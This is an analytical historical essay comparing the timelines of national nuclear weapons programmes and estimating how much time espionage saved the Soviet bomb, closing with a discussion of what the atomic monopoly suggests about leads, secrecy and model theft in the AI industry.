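| Britain | 1946 | 1941 | 1947 | 1952 | 5 to 11 |
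| France | 1954 | 1954 | 1955 | 1960 | 5 to 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1956 | about 1955 | 1964 | 8 to 9 |
| India | 1964 | 1964, then 1972 | about 1964 | 1974 | 2 to 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 1972 | about 1974 | 1998 | 24 to 26 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 1982 | not given | 2006 | 24 to 26 |

On the dates that Hymans and MacKenzie use, the Soviet Union reached a first test faster than any later country. Jo and Gartzke start the Soviet count in February 1943, when the project was tiny, and on their dates France was at least as quick. They start the British count in October 1941, when Churchill's government set up a project with the cover name Tube Alloys. Britain's first test came 11 years later, but the first four of those years are a poor guide to British ability because Britain soon put its effort into the American project.

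India's time to a first test is hard to measure because its work was interrupted. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri authorised work on a nuclear explosive in late 1964, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, cancelled it in 1966. Jo and Gartzke record that a group of scientists carried on without permission from 1967 to 1971. Gandhi authorised a new project in 1972, and India tested two years later. Counting from 1972 gives too short a time because it ignores the earlier work, but the ten years from 1964 include a long period when the government did not want a bomb.

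The end date can be just as uncertain. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts to 2009, which gives 29 years. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and Jo and Gartzke count it as nuclear-armed only from 1988, when it had weapon components ready for quick assembly. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, lists where scholars disagree on dates. He counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons.

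### Israel and South Africa

Two of those ten countries have never acknowledged a test, so the table leaves them out. One of them, Israel, has not acknowledged having nuclear weapons either. Jo and Gartzke date its programme from 1955 and consider it a nuclear state from 1966, when it was ready to assemble the necessary components. Hymans starts in 1958 and counts 15 years to operational weapons, which puts Israel's success about seven years later than Jo and Gartzke's date.

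South Africa was faster. Its minister of mines allowed research on nuclear explosives in 1971, Prime Minister John Vorster ordered a bomb in 1974, and the country had its first weapon in 1979. It built more in the 1980s, then dismantled them all before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. All members except those that already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 promise not to acquire them.

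### Britain: the same bomb, learned lawfully

Britain is the closest comparison with the Soviet Union, because both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers under Clement Attlee decided to develop one. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by British government historians, they acted against American wishes and while Britain was in desperate financial trouble. The absence of the ministers responsible for spending was no coincidence. Attlee and his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a bomb that did not depend on the United States, which had just cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information.

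The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 48 months after the order of August 1945. Britain tested its own off the west coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, almost 69 months after the ministers' decision, but work on the plutonium had begun before that decision. *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974), a set of extracts from the official history, records that at the end of 1945 the government asked the engineer Christopher Hinton to design and build the factories. Counted from then, Britain took nearly seven years.

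British scientists knew a good deal about the bomb because more than 20 of them had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. They had to leave their written records behind, so after the war they compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating all the American work. Klaus Fuchs was particularly helpful. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that his memory was outstanding because of his work for Moscow, and that he, unlike his colleagues, had brought papers away with him. At Harwell he also argued early on for long-term research, since the Nagasaki design would soon be obsolete. Britain lost his help when police arrested him in February 1950, 32 months before its first test.

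In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, the historian Michael Dennis compares Britain, which had Fuchs in person, with the Soviet Union, which had only the documents he supplied. Both had to reinvent the skills needed to build the bomb. The scientists who returned to Britain could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they knew little about plutonium metallurgy. They also ran into many practical problems with explosives, which they thought they understood. The women who assembled the electrical circuits often had to invent their methods and then practise them.

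Much work remained, as the project's growth suggests. In November 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the British programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

The British also gave up part of the advantage of copying the American design, which Khariton's team had followed much more closely. They thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete atomic weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. So William Penney, who led the weapon team, changed the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in mid-1951. The new version was more sensitive to imperfections, and trials with explosives did not reassure the team that it would work until the summer of 1952.

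Plutonium was late as well. A team of 12 British chemists and engineers in Canada, under Robert Spence, worked out how to separate it from used uranium, with only 20 milligrams of plutonium for their experiments. From their results, Hinton had to design a full-scale plant that nobody could enter for repairs once it was radioactive. A pilot plant in Canada was supposed to test the process first, but it ran a year late, and in the summer of 1949 Hinton feared that he would miss his deadline of March 1952. News of the pilot plant's first successful run reached London that June, on the morning of a crisis meeting. The factory at Windscale, in north-west England, just met the deadline, producing its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952.

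The test came six months later, so a fuller description of the American bomb could have brought it forward by about six months at most, unless the plutonium had also come sooner.

Britain differed from the Soviet Union mainly in the resources it was willing and able to commit. Officials told the project's staff that the work was supremely important, but other parts of the government resisted releasing skilled people for it. Stalin had shielded his project from such interference, and by 1951 it had over 600,000 workers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that Britain had fewer resources for making fissile material. Money alone might not have ended the delays. In 1949 Lord Portal, who was in charge of producing the material, told Hinton that even a million pounds spent on safety margins would be worthwhile. Hinton, who lacked experimental results, took this as a sign that Portal did not understand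 his problems.

Britain knew the design but still took longer than the Soviet Union, for reasons that had little to do with design. It might have been slower still without its Los Alamos veterans, so its slow progress doesn't show that the stolen design was useless to the Soviet Union.

### France and China

France knew much less about bomb design than Britain but took less time. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France authorised a weapons programme on 26 December 1954, and France held its first test in the Algerian Sahara just over five years later, on 13 February 1960. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, puts the explosion at 60 to 70 kilotons, unusually large for a first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that the French had tried to copy an earlier bomb.

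French scientists in the wartime Allied project worked on fissile material rather than weapons. Bertrand Goldschmidt, for example, led the section in Montreal that developed a way of separating plutonium. This experience may have been more useful than a bomb drawing, given how long Britain waited for its plutonium.

France also started later, when much more was known to be possible. Until Britain tested a bomb in 1952, many French officials had thought only a superpower could build one. The French project then grew quickly, from more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those producing plutonium, to about three times as many in 1959. France moved this fast without consistent support from its prime ministers, since several of Mendès France's successors would have preferred to forget his decision.

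China had more outside help, but most of it was not about bomb design. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to supply a prototype bomb, then broke that promise. It did provide a reactor, a cyclotron and data for designing a uranium enrichment plant, and it helped train thousands of Chinese engineers. Soviet weapon specialists in China told their hosts so little that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, two bomb designers left behind shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese could still read.

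China tested an implosion bomb on 16 October 1964, almost nine years after Mao Zedong approved the project and about four years after the Soviet experts left. The bomb used enriched uranium, unlike the first Soviet, British and French bombs. Several hundred thousand people took part in the project, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to find and refine uranium. China already had enrichment data when Soviet aid ended, so it is a poor example of a country working alone.

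### Why Pakistan's test date is misleading

Pakistan could build a bomb years before it tested one in 1998. Jo and Gartzke count it as a nuclear state from 1987, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its enrichment programme, strongly hinted that it had the capability. That date would cut the interval from 26 years to 15. Hymans counts 18 years, to about 1990, when Pakistan allegedly had working but untested weapons. Neither date is firm, because Khan's hint was also useful as a warning to India. The decision to test was political, and Pakistan made it only after India had tested again that May.

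Pakistan had an unusual amount of help. Khan had learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. American officials said that China had supplied the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested, and Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs.

Pakistan had a proven design but still needed several years of work on implosion. One American official said that having a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". These claims come from officials and journalists, not from Pakistani records, but they fit what happened at Sarov and in Britain.

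### Skills that documents do not carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi explain such delays by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in a document. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* summarises their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it through practice, usually beside someone who already has it. A spy who copies a drawing therefore does not pass on the skill needed to use it.

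MacKenzie and Spinardi draw some of their evidence from Los Alamos, where physicists first thought that making a bomb would be simple once they had the material, yet the technical staff grew to about 3,000 in under three years. They also interviewed American weapon designers, who said that their computer programs only approximated a real explosion, and that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The designers estimated that the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

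The third sort is the record of later projects, all of which took longer than the Manhattan Project. The most striking example is the second American weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its cleared staff had access to the written results of Los Alamos, yet its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first left its supporting tower standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

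A shortage of uranium or plutonium cannot explain Livermore's failures, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock. But it had chosen to try new designs instead of copying those of Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that design skill is very hard to acquire. They wrote before North Korea's first test failed in 2006.

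They raise other objections to their own argument. The designers they interviewed had an interest in stressing the need for experience, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. Those designers also worked on advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than a simple first bomb. Countries can now buy computers and instruments that wartime scientists lacked. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the hydrogen bomb. The United States took more than seven years to go from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, while China took less than three and Britain about five.

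Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and makes it more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. The Soviet project fits this well, because KB-11 had to repeat much of the American work but finished before the plutonium was ready.

### Hymans on management

Tacit knowledge can explain why copying takes time, but not why later countries were often slower than earlier ones. Many experts had expected later countries to be faster. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialised countries would find it easy to make bombs.

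Hymans counts 17 serious attempts to build a bomb. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) he blames bad management for the later attempts' poorer record. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when leaders let them control their own work and appeal to their professional pride and patriotism. A ruler unchecked by strong institutions can easily overrule experts, promote flatterers and set researchers against each other, and is more likely to interfere the more he wants a bomb.

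Hymans uses China under Mao to support his case, though it looks like a counterexample. Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of the project, valued expertise above political loyalty and described himself as a servant of his experts. The bomb was ready three years ahead of its original target date. Hymans thinks that if it had been late, the Cultural Revolution, the violent political campaign Mao began in 1966, would probably have wrecked the project.

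Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. It spent about a billion dollars during the 1980s but had produced no highly enriched uranium by the Gulf War of 1991. Its scientists began enthusiastically after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Hymans says their leaders' distrust and bullying wore down their enthusiasm. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the failure to a shortage of skilled people. The two explanations overlap, because people on a badly run project have little chance to build up skill. Libya bought bomb blueprints and a complete set of parts for an enrichment plant from Khan's smuggling network. When international inspectors came to remove the equipment, much of it was still in its packing crates.

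Hymans finds several other explanations for the slowdown too weak. He argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot account for most of it, because inspections were feeble until the early 1990s and had missed Iraq's huge project. Poverty cannot explain it either, since the countries that failed were on average richer than those that succeeded. Most of the later countries also had experience with research reactors, which the earliest projects had lacked.

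The Soviet case only partly fits his theory. He lists the Soviet Union among the countries whose scientists had real control over their work. Stalin did promise Kurchatov broad support, but Kapitsa left complaining that scientists had too little authority, and Khariton's colleagues worked in fear. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) agreed that the book's cases show the value of good management, but noted that its theory went much further.

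### Small numbers and differing urgency

The 17-year average covers only three countries: South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). Without North Korea, it falls to 11.5 years. South Africa was faster than the average project of the earlier period. The later projects' high failure rate is better evidence of a slowdown because it is based on more cases, but some of those governments gave up for reasons other than incompetence. South Korea, whose project Hymans counts as abandoned, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection.

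Governments also differed in how badly they wanted a bomb. The United States was at war and Stalin thought his country was in danger, while India stopped for several years and Pakistan waited to test. Hymans counters that France succeeded quickly under hesitant leaders, but one case cannot show that urgency made no difference elsewhere.

Nearly every country had to make its own fissile material while it designed its bomb, so the total times do not show how long the design alone would have taken. This is the most serious problem with using them to judge the effect of espionage. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nobody can use these records to say how many months or years it takes to design a bomb. The Soviet Union took four years, less than Britain or France, but that comparison likewise cannot separate the effect of Fuchs's papers from the effects of Stalin's priorities and the uranium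 from Eastern Europe.

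## How estimates of the time saved by spying have changed since 1950

Published estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from a year or less to about three years, and most fall between one and two. They have changed little since 1950, although historians have identified more spies and Russia has published hundreds of documents from the Soviet bomb project. Few people who gave a figure explained how they reached it. Their reasoning matters because the first Soviet bomb had to wait for its plutonium, and a stolen bomb design could not speed up plutonium production.

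### The American estimates of 1950 and 1951

In November 1950, nine months after Fuchs's arrest, AEC chairman Gordon Dean told an American magazine that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean thought that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The article does not mention any calculation behind his estimate.

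In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It reasoned that if the United States had known early in the Second World War what Moscow had learned through espionage by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. The Soviet Union could, for example, avoid many of the mistakes the Americans had made while building three kinds of enrichment plant.

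This comparison probably overstates what the spies contributed. By the end of 1945 they had supplied some information that was also in the Smyth Report, such as which enrichment methods the Americans had used, so Moscow would have learned it anyway. The United States had no such report in 1942. The committee was also estimating progress in the whole Soviet programme, including the ability to attack the West with atomic bombs, not just the date of the first test. Fuchs's information on gaseous diffusion could help the Soviet Union build up a stockpile, but the Soviet diffusion plant produced no highly enriched uranium until after the test.

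The committee's list of spies included Pontecorvo, though nobody has shown that he spied, and left out Hall, Koval and Seborer. Correcting the list would not change the 18-month estimate much, because the committee did not reach it by adding up what each person had passed on. The committee also accepted that the Soviet Union could have ended the monopoly without spies.

### The argument over credit in the 1990s

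After the Soviet Union collapsed, former intelligence officers and physicists argued publicly about who deserved credit for the Soviet bomb. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior KGB officer, made the most extreme claim, that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr had helped Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war, investigated in 1994 and found the charges wholly unsubstantiated.

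Other veterans hinted at a larger network than the public knew. Anatoly Yatskov, who had supervised Harry Gold in New York, said that the FBI had uncovered perhaps less than half of his network. KGB sources spoke of ten agents of Fuchs's calibre, whose names would not come out before the twenty-first century. The Federation of American Scientists thought that about ten unknown scientists might have spied, and cited estimates from unnamed sources that the spies had saved the Soviet Union about two years. But it also took seriously the supposed Los Alamos spy Perseus. Klehr and Haynes have since concluded that he never existed.

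In 1993 Khariton and Smirnov replied that some members of the secret services might have exaggerated their role. The prewar research they stressed, according to *Soviet scientists speak out*, explains why Soviet physicists could understand the stolen papers. It does not show when the physicists would have built a bomb without those papers, so the spies could still have saved a year or more even if some exaggerated their role.

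Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence veteran, then largely took the physicists' side at the 1996 conference. He said that espionage had brought the first test forward, but only because competent scientists could interpret the information. Soviet intelligence had connections into Hanford and Oak Ridge, he said, yet found it virtually impossible to steal the practical details of separating plutonium, working the metal and making a weapon. He concluded that the meeting had disproved the theory that espionage played the most important role.

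Barkovsky's view carries weight because he had every reason to praise his own service, though Reed and Kramish thought he was being generous to the scientists. They were more sceptical of the other speakers, who repeatedly said they had worked without foreign intelligence. Kurchatov had passed off stolen findings as his own suggestions, so most of his staff could not have known they were using it.

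Arkady Brisch, who ran experiments with explosives at KB-11, said in an interview that many competent scientists believed Fuchs's information on the American bomb had gained the Soviet Union "only a year at the most". This estimate is lower than most American ones partly because it covers only information about the bomb that the United States tested in July 1945, not the earlier reports on plutonium, reactors and enrichment.

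### Holloway's judgement and the later evidence

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* was the first comprehensive history of the Soviet bomb project. A Carnegie Quarterly article about the book gives 1951 or 1952 as the likeliest date for a Soviet bomb made without intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved between 16 and 40 months. In 2018 Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have managed without the intelligence, though more slowly. Russia had released many more documents by then, and he thought they would change some things in his book but not its fundamental story.

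Other scholars have used those documents without arriving at a new figure. Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, draws on a large Russian collection published between 1998 and 2010 and finds that foreign intelligence let Soviet scientists skip much slow, expensive experimental work. But secrecy made the intelligence less useful, because the intelligence services at first kept nearly all of it to themselves and physicists received it late. Zhang concludes that the Soviet Union could have done all the research independently with more time and resources.

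Some recent Russian writing gives no credit to foreign help. The abstract of Chernyshev's *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (2025) describes a country that succeeded in complete isolation and "without any assistance". But the Soviet project used uranium that Khariton and Kikoin found in Germany, and its first bomb was based on an American design.

Oscar Seborer's spying on bomb design does not explain much about the date of the Soviet test, though its discovery briefly seemed to call for a higher estimate of the time saved. Newser's *Newly Uncovered Atomic Spy May Have Been Key for Soviets* (2020) suggested that the three Los Alamos spies already known had not supplied enough to explain how quickly the Soviet Union caught up. But Beria had a detailed description of the bomb by October 1945, and the test still took almost four more years because the project was short of uranium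 and then of plutonium.

The table gives the main estimates, including the one by Burr.

| Date | Source | Time saved | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Dean, in the Wanganui Chronicle | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs alone |
| 1951 | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Four people; the whole Soviet programme |
| 1994 | Federation of American Scientists | About 2 years | Fuchs, Nunn May and perhaps ten unknown spies |
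| 1995 | Carnegie Quarterly, on Holloway's book | 16 to 40 months | All intelligence about the American bomb |
| After 1997 | Brisch | A year at most | Fuchs's information on the American bomb |
| 2009 | Burr | 1 to 2 years | Espionage in general |

These six estimates are not independent, and later writers may simply have repeated the early American figure. Forecasts by people who knew nothing of the spying provide another check, but they disagree as much as the later estimates do. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, physicists in 1946 expected other countries to need about five years, which implied a Soviet bomb in 1951 and a saving of about two years. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought 1952 was the earliest likely date. But the Franck committee had expected a rival to catch up by August 1949 at the latest, which would mean the spies saved no time.

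### Why a ready design may have saved little time

A country can test a plutonium bomb only when it has both a working design and enough plutonium, so the date depends on whichever comes later.

KB-11 had solved its design problems by January 1949. Reed and Kramish report that there was enough plutonium for the first bomb by the end of June, though deliveries continued until August. Trial assemblies began on 18 August, and the test followed 11 days later. So the design was ready five to seven months before the plutonium.

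Those roughly six months have to be subtracted from any estimate of the time the stolen design saved. If KB-11 had needed an extra year to design a bomb by itself, the test would have come only about six months later than it did. Two extra years of design work would have delayed the test by about 18 months, and six extra months would not have delayed it at all. The number of months to subtract may be somewhat smaller, because KB-11 used the spring and summer of 1949 for trials and some components may not have been ready in January.

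The main objection to this argument is that the spies sent information on reactors as well as bomb drawings, and the test date depended on how soon the reactor was built. Saving a month on the reactor could bring the test forward by a month, while saving a month on the bomb's design might not change the date at all. A few vague reports about graphite and plutonium in 1943 could therefore have saved as much time as the detailed description of the bomb in 1945.

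### Comparing the two countries stage by stage

The United States took 31 months from its first reactor to its first test, and the Soviet Union took 32. The two programs differ in two ways when this interval is split at the start of the first production reactor. The table also includes the time before the first reactor, counted from Groves's appointment in September 1942 for the United States and from Stalin's order of 20 August 1945 for the Soviet Union.

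| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main effort to first reactor | 2.5 months | 16 months |
| First reactor to first production reactor | 22 months | 17.5 months |
| First production reactor to first test | 9.5 months | 14.5 months |
| Total | 34 months | 48 months |

The Soviet Union lost nearly all of its 14 months in the first stage, while looking for uranium and learning to refine it. American scientists had been working towards a reactor well before Groves took over, so the figure of 2.5 months understates how long they took. But Kurchatov's laboratory had also existed for more than two years by August 1945.

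In the second stage, the Soviet Union was four and a half months faster than the United States. According to Reed and Kramish, it had foreign information on graphite reactors, including an intelligence warning about xenon. Its production reactor had enough margin to keep running despite xenon, which had stopped the first Hanford reactor. Espionage was only one reason for the speed. Soviet engineers had also started designing the production reactor long before the experimental one ran, and Stalin's officials accepted risks to workers that DuPont would not have taken.

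After its production reactor started, the Soviet Union was five months slower than the United States, although it had a bomb design from the beginning. The nine-week repair of early 1949 accounts for only about two of those months. The United States also had more than one reactor at Hanford. Much of the remaining delay came from the difficulty of plutonium chemistry, the subject that Barkovsky said spies could help with least. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at the plutonium works, told the 1996 conference that the Radium Institute's separation process purified the plutonium far less well than predicted. The chemists had to redevelop it with ordinary university laboratory equipment. Only 40 per cent of the plutonium metal they made survived the manufacture of parts, and much of the rest was lost as waste or as dust that settled on the ceiling.

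The pattern fits the idea that the spies helped most where their information was best, but can't prove that idea. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States and had lost much of its industry in the war, so without the intelligence it might have taken far longer than 32 months. On that view, even matching the American pace suggests that the intelligence helped a great deal. But poverty also delayed the plutonium, which made an early bomb design less useful.

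### Estimating each benefit separately

Espionage could have saved the Soviet project time by prompting an earlier start, pointing it to a better route to the bomb, supplying a finished design and making a failed test less likely. The estimates below are of how much longer the bomb would have taken if Moscow had received no secrets from the Allied projects but had still seen the destruction of Hiroshima, read the Smyth Report and occupied eastern Germany. They are judgements, and some are based on little evidence.

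The intelligence clearly contributed to the earlier start. According to Zhang, military intelligence began writing to the Academy of Sciences in May 1942 to ask whether atomic energy might have a military use. The Academy answered that it had no information about foreign work and did not think such a use likely during the war. Left to its own judgement, it would probably have waited. Spies in Britain were one source of alarm, and a captured German officer's notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb was another. Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, obtained the notebook that spring and passed the information to Stalin.

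If there had been no project before Hiroshima, Stalin would almost certainly have ordered one afterwards. By prompting an earlier start, the spies therefore gained the Soviet Union at most the work done between 1942 and August 1945, when the project was very small. Much of that work still had to wait for uranium in 1946. The most valuable result of the early project may have been Khariton and Kikoin's trip to Germany in May 1945. They knew to look for uranium, and Kurchatov thought that what they found saved a year. Without a project, Soviet officials might have found the uranium months later or lost track of it. A reasonable estimate of the time saved by the earlier start is 3 to 12 months.

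The better choice of route overlaps with this. British and American secrets led Kurchatov to plutonium in March 1943, and Zhang writes that further reports had confirmed by July that it could be used in a bomb. In May 1944 Kurchatov rejected the widespread Soviet belief that the uranium problem had no technical solution, crediting both secret foreign material and his own laboratory's work. In December 1944 intelligence officers obtained detailed Los Alamos measurements of uranium-235 and plutonium. Soviet chemists had no plutonium of their own to measure until 1947.

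Even without spying, the Smyth Report would have pointed the Soviet Union to plutonium, 29 months after Kurchatov's memorandum. The spies added detail, such as measurements and reports on graphite reactors. Their reports also spread the effort more widely. Zhang records that the Soviet project learned of uranium-233 from agents and in September 1945 decided on large-scale work to produce it, which contributed nothing to the first bomb. Soviet engineers took four and a half months less than the Americans to reach a production reactor, which is a rough guide to the net benefit of spying. An estimate of 3 to 6 months saved seems fair.

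The time saved by having a ready design is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how quickly KB-11 would have found one. Fuchs had warned Moscow that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium from a reactor. Without him, Soviet physicists would have had to discover this themselves, sometime between obtaining their first milligrams of plutonium in 1947 and the separation plant's first output in early 1949. They would probably have looked for the problem early, since Georgii Flerov, who led KB-11's research on critical mass, had helped discover spontaneous fission, the cause of the problem.

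Los Alamos took 12 months to go from giving up the plutonium gun to a successful test. If KB-11, the much smaller Soviet design bureau, had needed one to two years, it would have been ready between 1948 and early 1951. The plutonium was not available until the summer of 1949, so the stolen design would have saved between zero and about 18 months.

The Soviet Union's own design of September 1951, which came 25 months after its copy of the American bomb, provides a partial check on estimates of the time saved. Work on the copy may have delayed the Soviet design, but it also taught the designers a great deal. The hydrogen bomb is a reason not to set the estimate too low, since Soviet physicists reached the two-stage design about three years after the Americans.

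The lower risk of failure mattered a great deal to the people in charge. Artemov (2020), in *Slagaemye uspekha sovetskogo atomnogo proekta* ("The ingredients of the Soviet atomic project's success"), writes that Beria, Kurchatov and others thought an original approach would make failure more likely and postpone the bomb indefinitely. Stalin agreed. But the lower risk probably saved little time on average. If an original design had a one-in-five chance of failing, and a second attempt took 6 to 12 months, the expected delay would be between one and two and a half months. Those odds are only an illustration, but nearly every country's first test succeeded. If Beria had punished the scientists after a failure in 1949, that could have delayed the project by much more than the time needed to make another bomb.

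| Benefit of espionage | Estimated saving | Would it have brought the plutonium forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier start | 3 to 12 months | Yes |
| Better choice of route | 3 to 6 months | Yes |
| Ready bomb design | 0 to 18 months | No |
| Less risk of a failed test | 1 to 2.5 months on average | No |

### A defensible range

Some of the savings in the table overlap, so adding them all would count some time twice and give a total of as much as three years. The earlier start and the better route both made the plutonium available sooner, so their savings can be added, giving 6 to 18 months. The design work went on at the same time. Without the spies, the test would have had to wait for whichever was later, the plutonium or the design, so the total saving is still 6 to 18 months. Allowing for the chance of a failed test extends the upper end to nearly two years.

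The spies probably saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, with a little over a year as a reasonable central guess. Without them, the first Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. This estimate is close to Dean's figure of 1950, but it relies less on Fuchs's description of the bomb and more on the earlier reports. The case for three years is weaker because it requires either a very slow start after Hiroshima or a long search for a working design.

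The most useful new evidence would be the GRU's files. They might show who supplied the information on graphite reactors and whether Barkovsky's "connections" at Hanford provided anything useful. KB-11's internal records for the first half of 1949 could establish which component was finished last, and so how long the design was ready before the plutonium was. It would also help to know how far Soviet physicists had got with their own bomb in 1945, before they put it aside, and when they first measured spontaneous fission in their own plutonium.

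### Whether a year or two mattered

The Korean War is the main reason to think that the time saved by spying mattered. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Burr thinks that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-Sung. If spying saved the Soviets more than ten months, then without it Stalin would have had to decide on the invasion before he had the bomb.

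But Stalin had already taken serious risks without a bomb, such as blockading Berlin in 1948. In 1946 he had told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's view that the 1949 test did not make Stalin feel secure, because the Soviet Union still had no significant atomic force. The communist victory in China had also changed the balance in Asia shortly before the invasion. The bomb may have added to Stalin's confidence, but nobody has shown that he would have refused Kim without it.

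The effect on the United States is easier to trace. Within five months of learning about the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue and called for a new national strategy. A later test would probably have delayed both decisions, though perhaps not for long, since the foreword to Shamberg's study also attributes the policy change to events in China and Korea.

A longer monopoly might also have tempted the United States to use it. Reed and Kramish name three Air Force generals who advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. But the government had not acted on such advice during the four years of the monopoly, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the West had not been inclined to use its advantage to expand or attack. The West still had most of that advantage when the Korean War began.

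## What the atomic case suggests about leads in AI

The atomic monopoly is now often cited in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where American companies lead and Chinese ones are close behind. Some writers conclude from it that AI companies must guard their secrets much better, and others that governments should prepare for rivals to catch up anyway. Critics think the comparison leads to bad policy.

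### Uses of the comparison since 2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. To see how large a lead is usual in technological races, he tabulated when different countries first had atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, satellites, long-range missiles and other strategic technologies. The gaps ranged from months to years. He thought the outcome for AI depended on how fast it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months could be decisive if that took days or weeks, but several projects would probably develop side by side if it took decades.

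In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for much tighter security at American AI laboratories. He argued that they were so poorly protected that China could easily take their research ideas, and later their finished models. One precedent he cited was that Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, and the German project never corrected its own mistaken figure. The example is sound, but it shows secrecy working against a country with no spies in the laboratory. The Soviet Union had several spies at Los Alamos, even though the rules there were much stricter than at any AI company in 2024.

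American officials have also taken the Manhattan Project as a model. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI, and that in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, in which he acknowledged that the monopoly was over. It argues that the United States needs clear federal rules for AI, both to keep its lead and to manage the technology's spread.

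Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, though she keeps part of the analogy as a warning about concentrated power. The heads of AI companies decide more or less alone when to release a powerful model, much as an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. But the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. She wants the government to have time to deal with those threats, and a project organised around speed, as Groves's was, would leave it very little.

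### Feasibility, ideas, chips and finished models

The AI models discussed here generate text, computer code and much else. Companies train them by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which takes thousands of specialised chips. A rival needs much the same things as a country that wanted an atomic bomb: knowledge that the technology is possible, design information, and scarce materials and facilities.

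The public release of an AI model shows that such a model can be built, as Hiroshima showed for the atomic bomb. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. A release also reveals more than Hiroshima did, because anyone who pays for a model can ask it questions and study the answers, while nobody could learn how to build the bomb from the ruins of a city.

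Research ideas correspond to design information, and many of them are public. In 2017, Google researchers published the attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh each piece of text against the others. It underlies every large language model, according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). Companies now keep more of their methods secret, but not always successfully. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another American AI company, accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. The code showed how the tool worked but did not include the model behind it.

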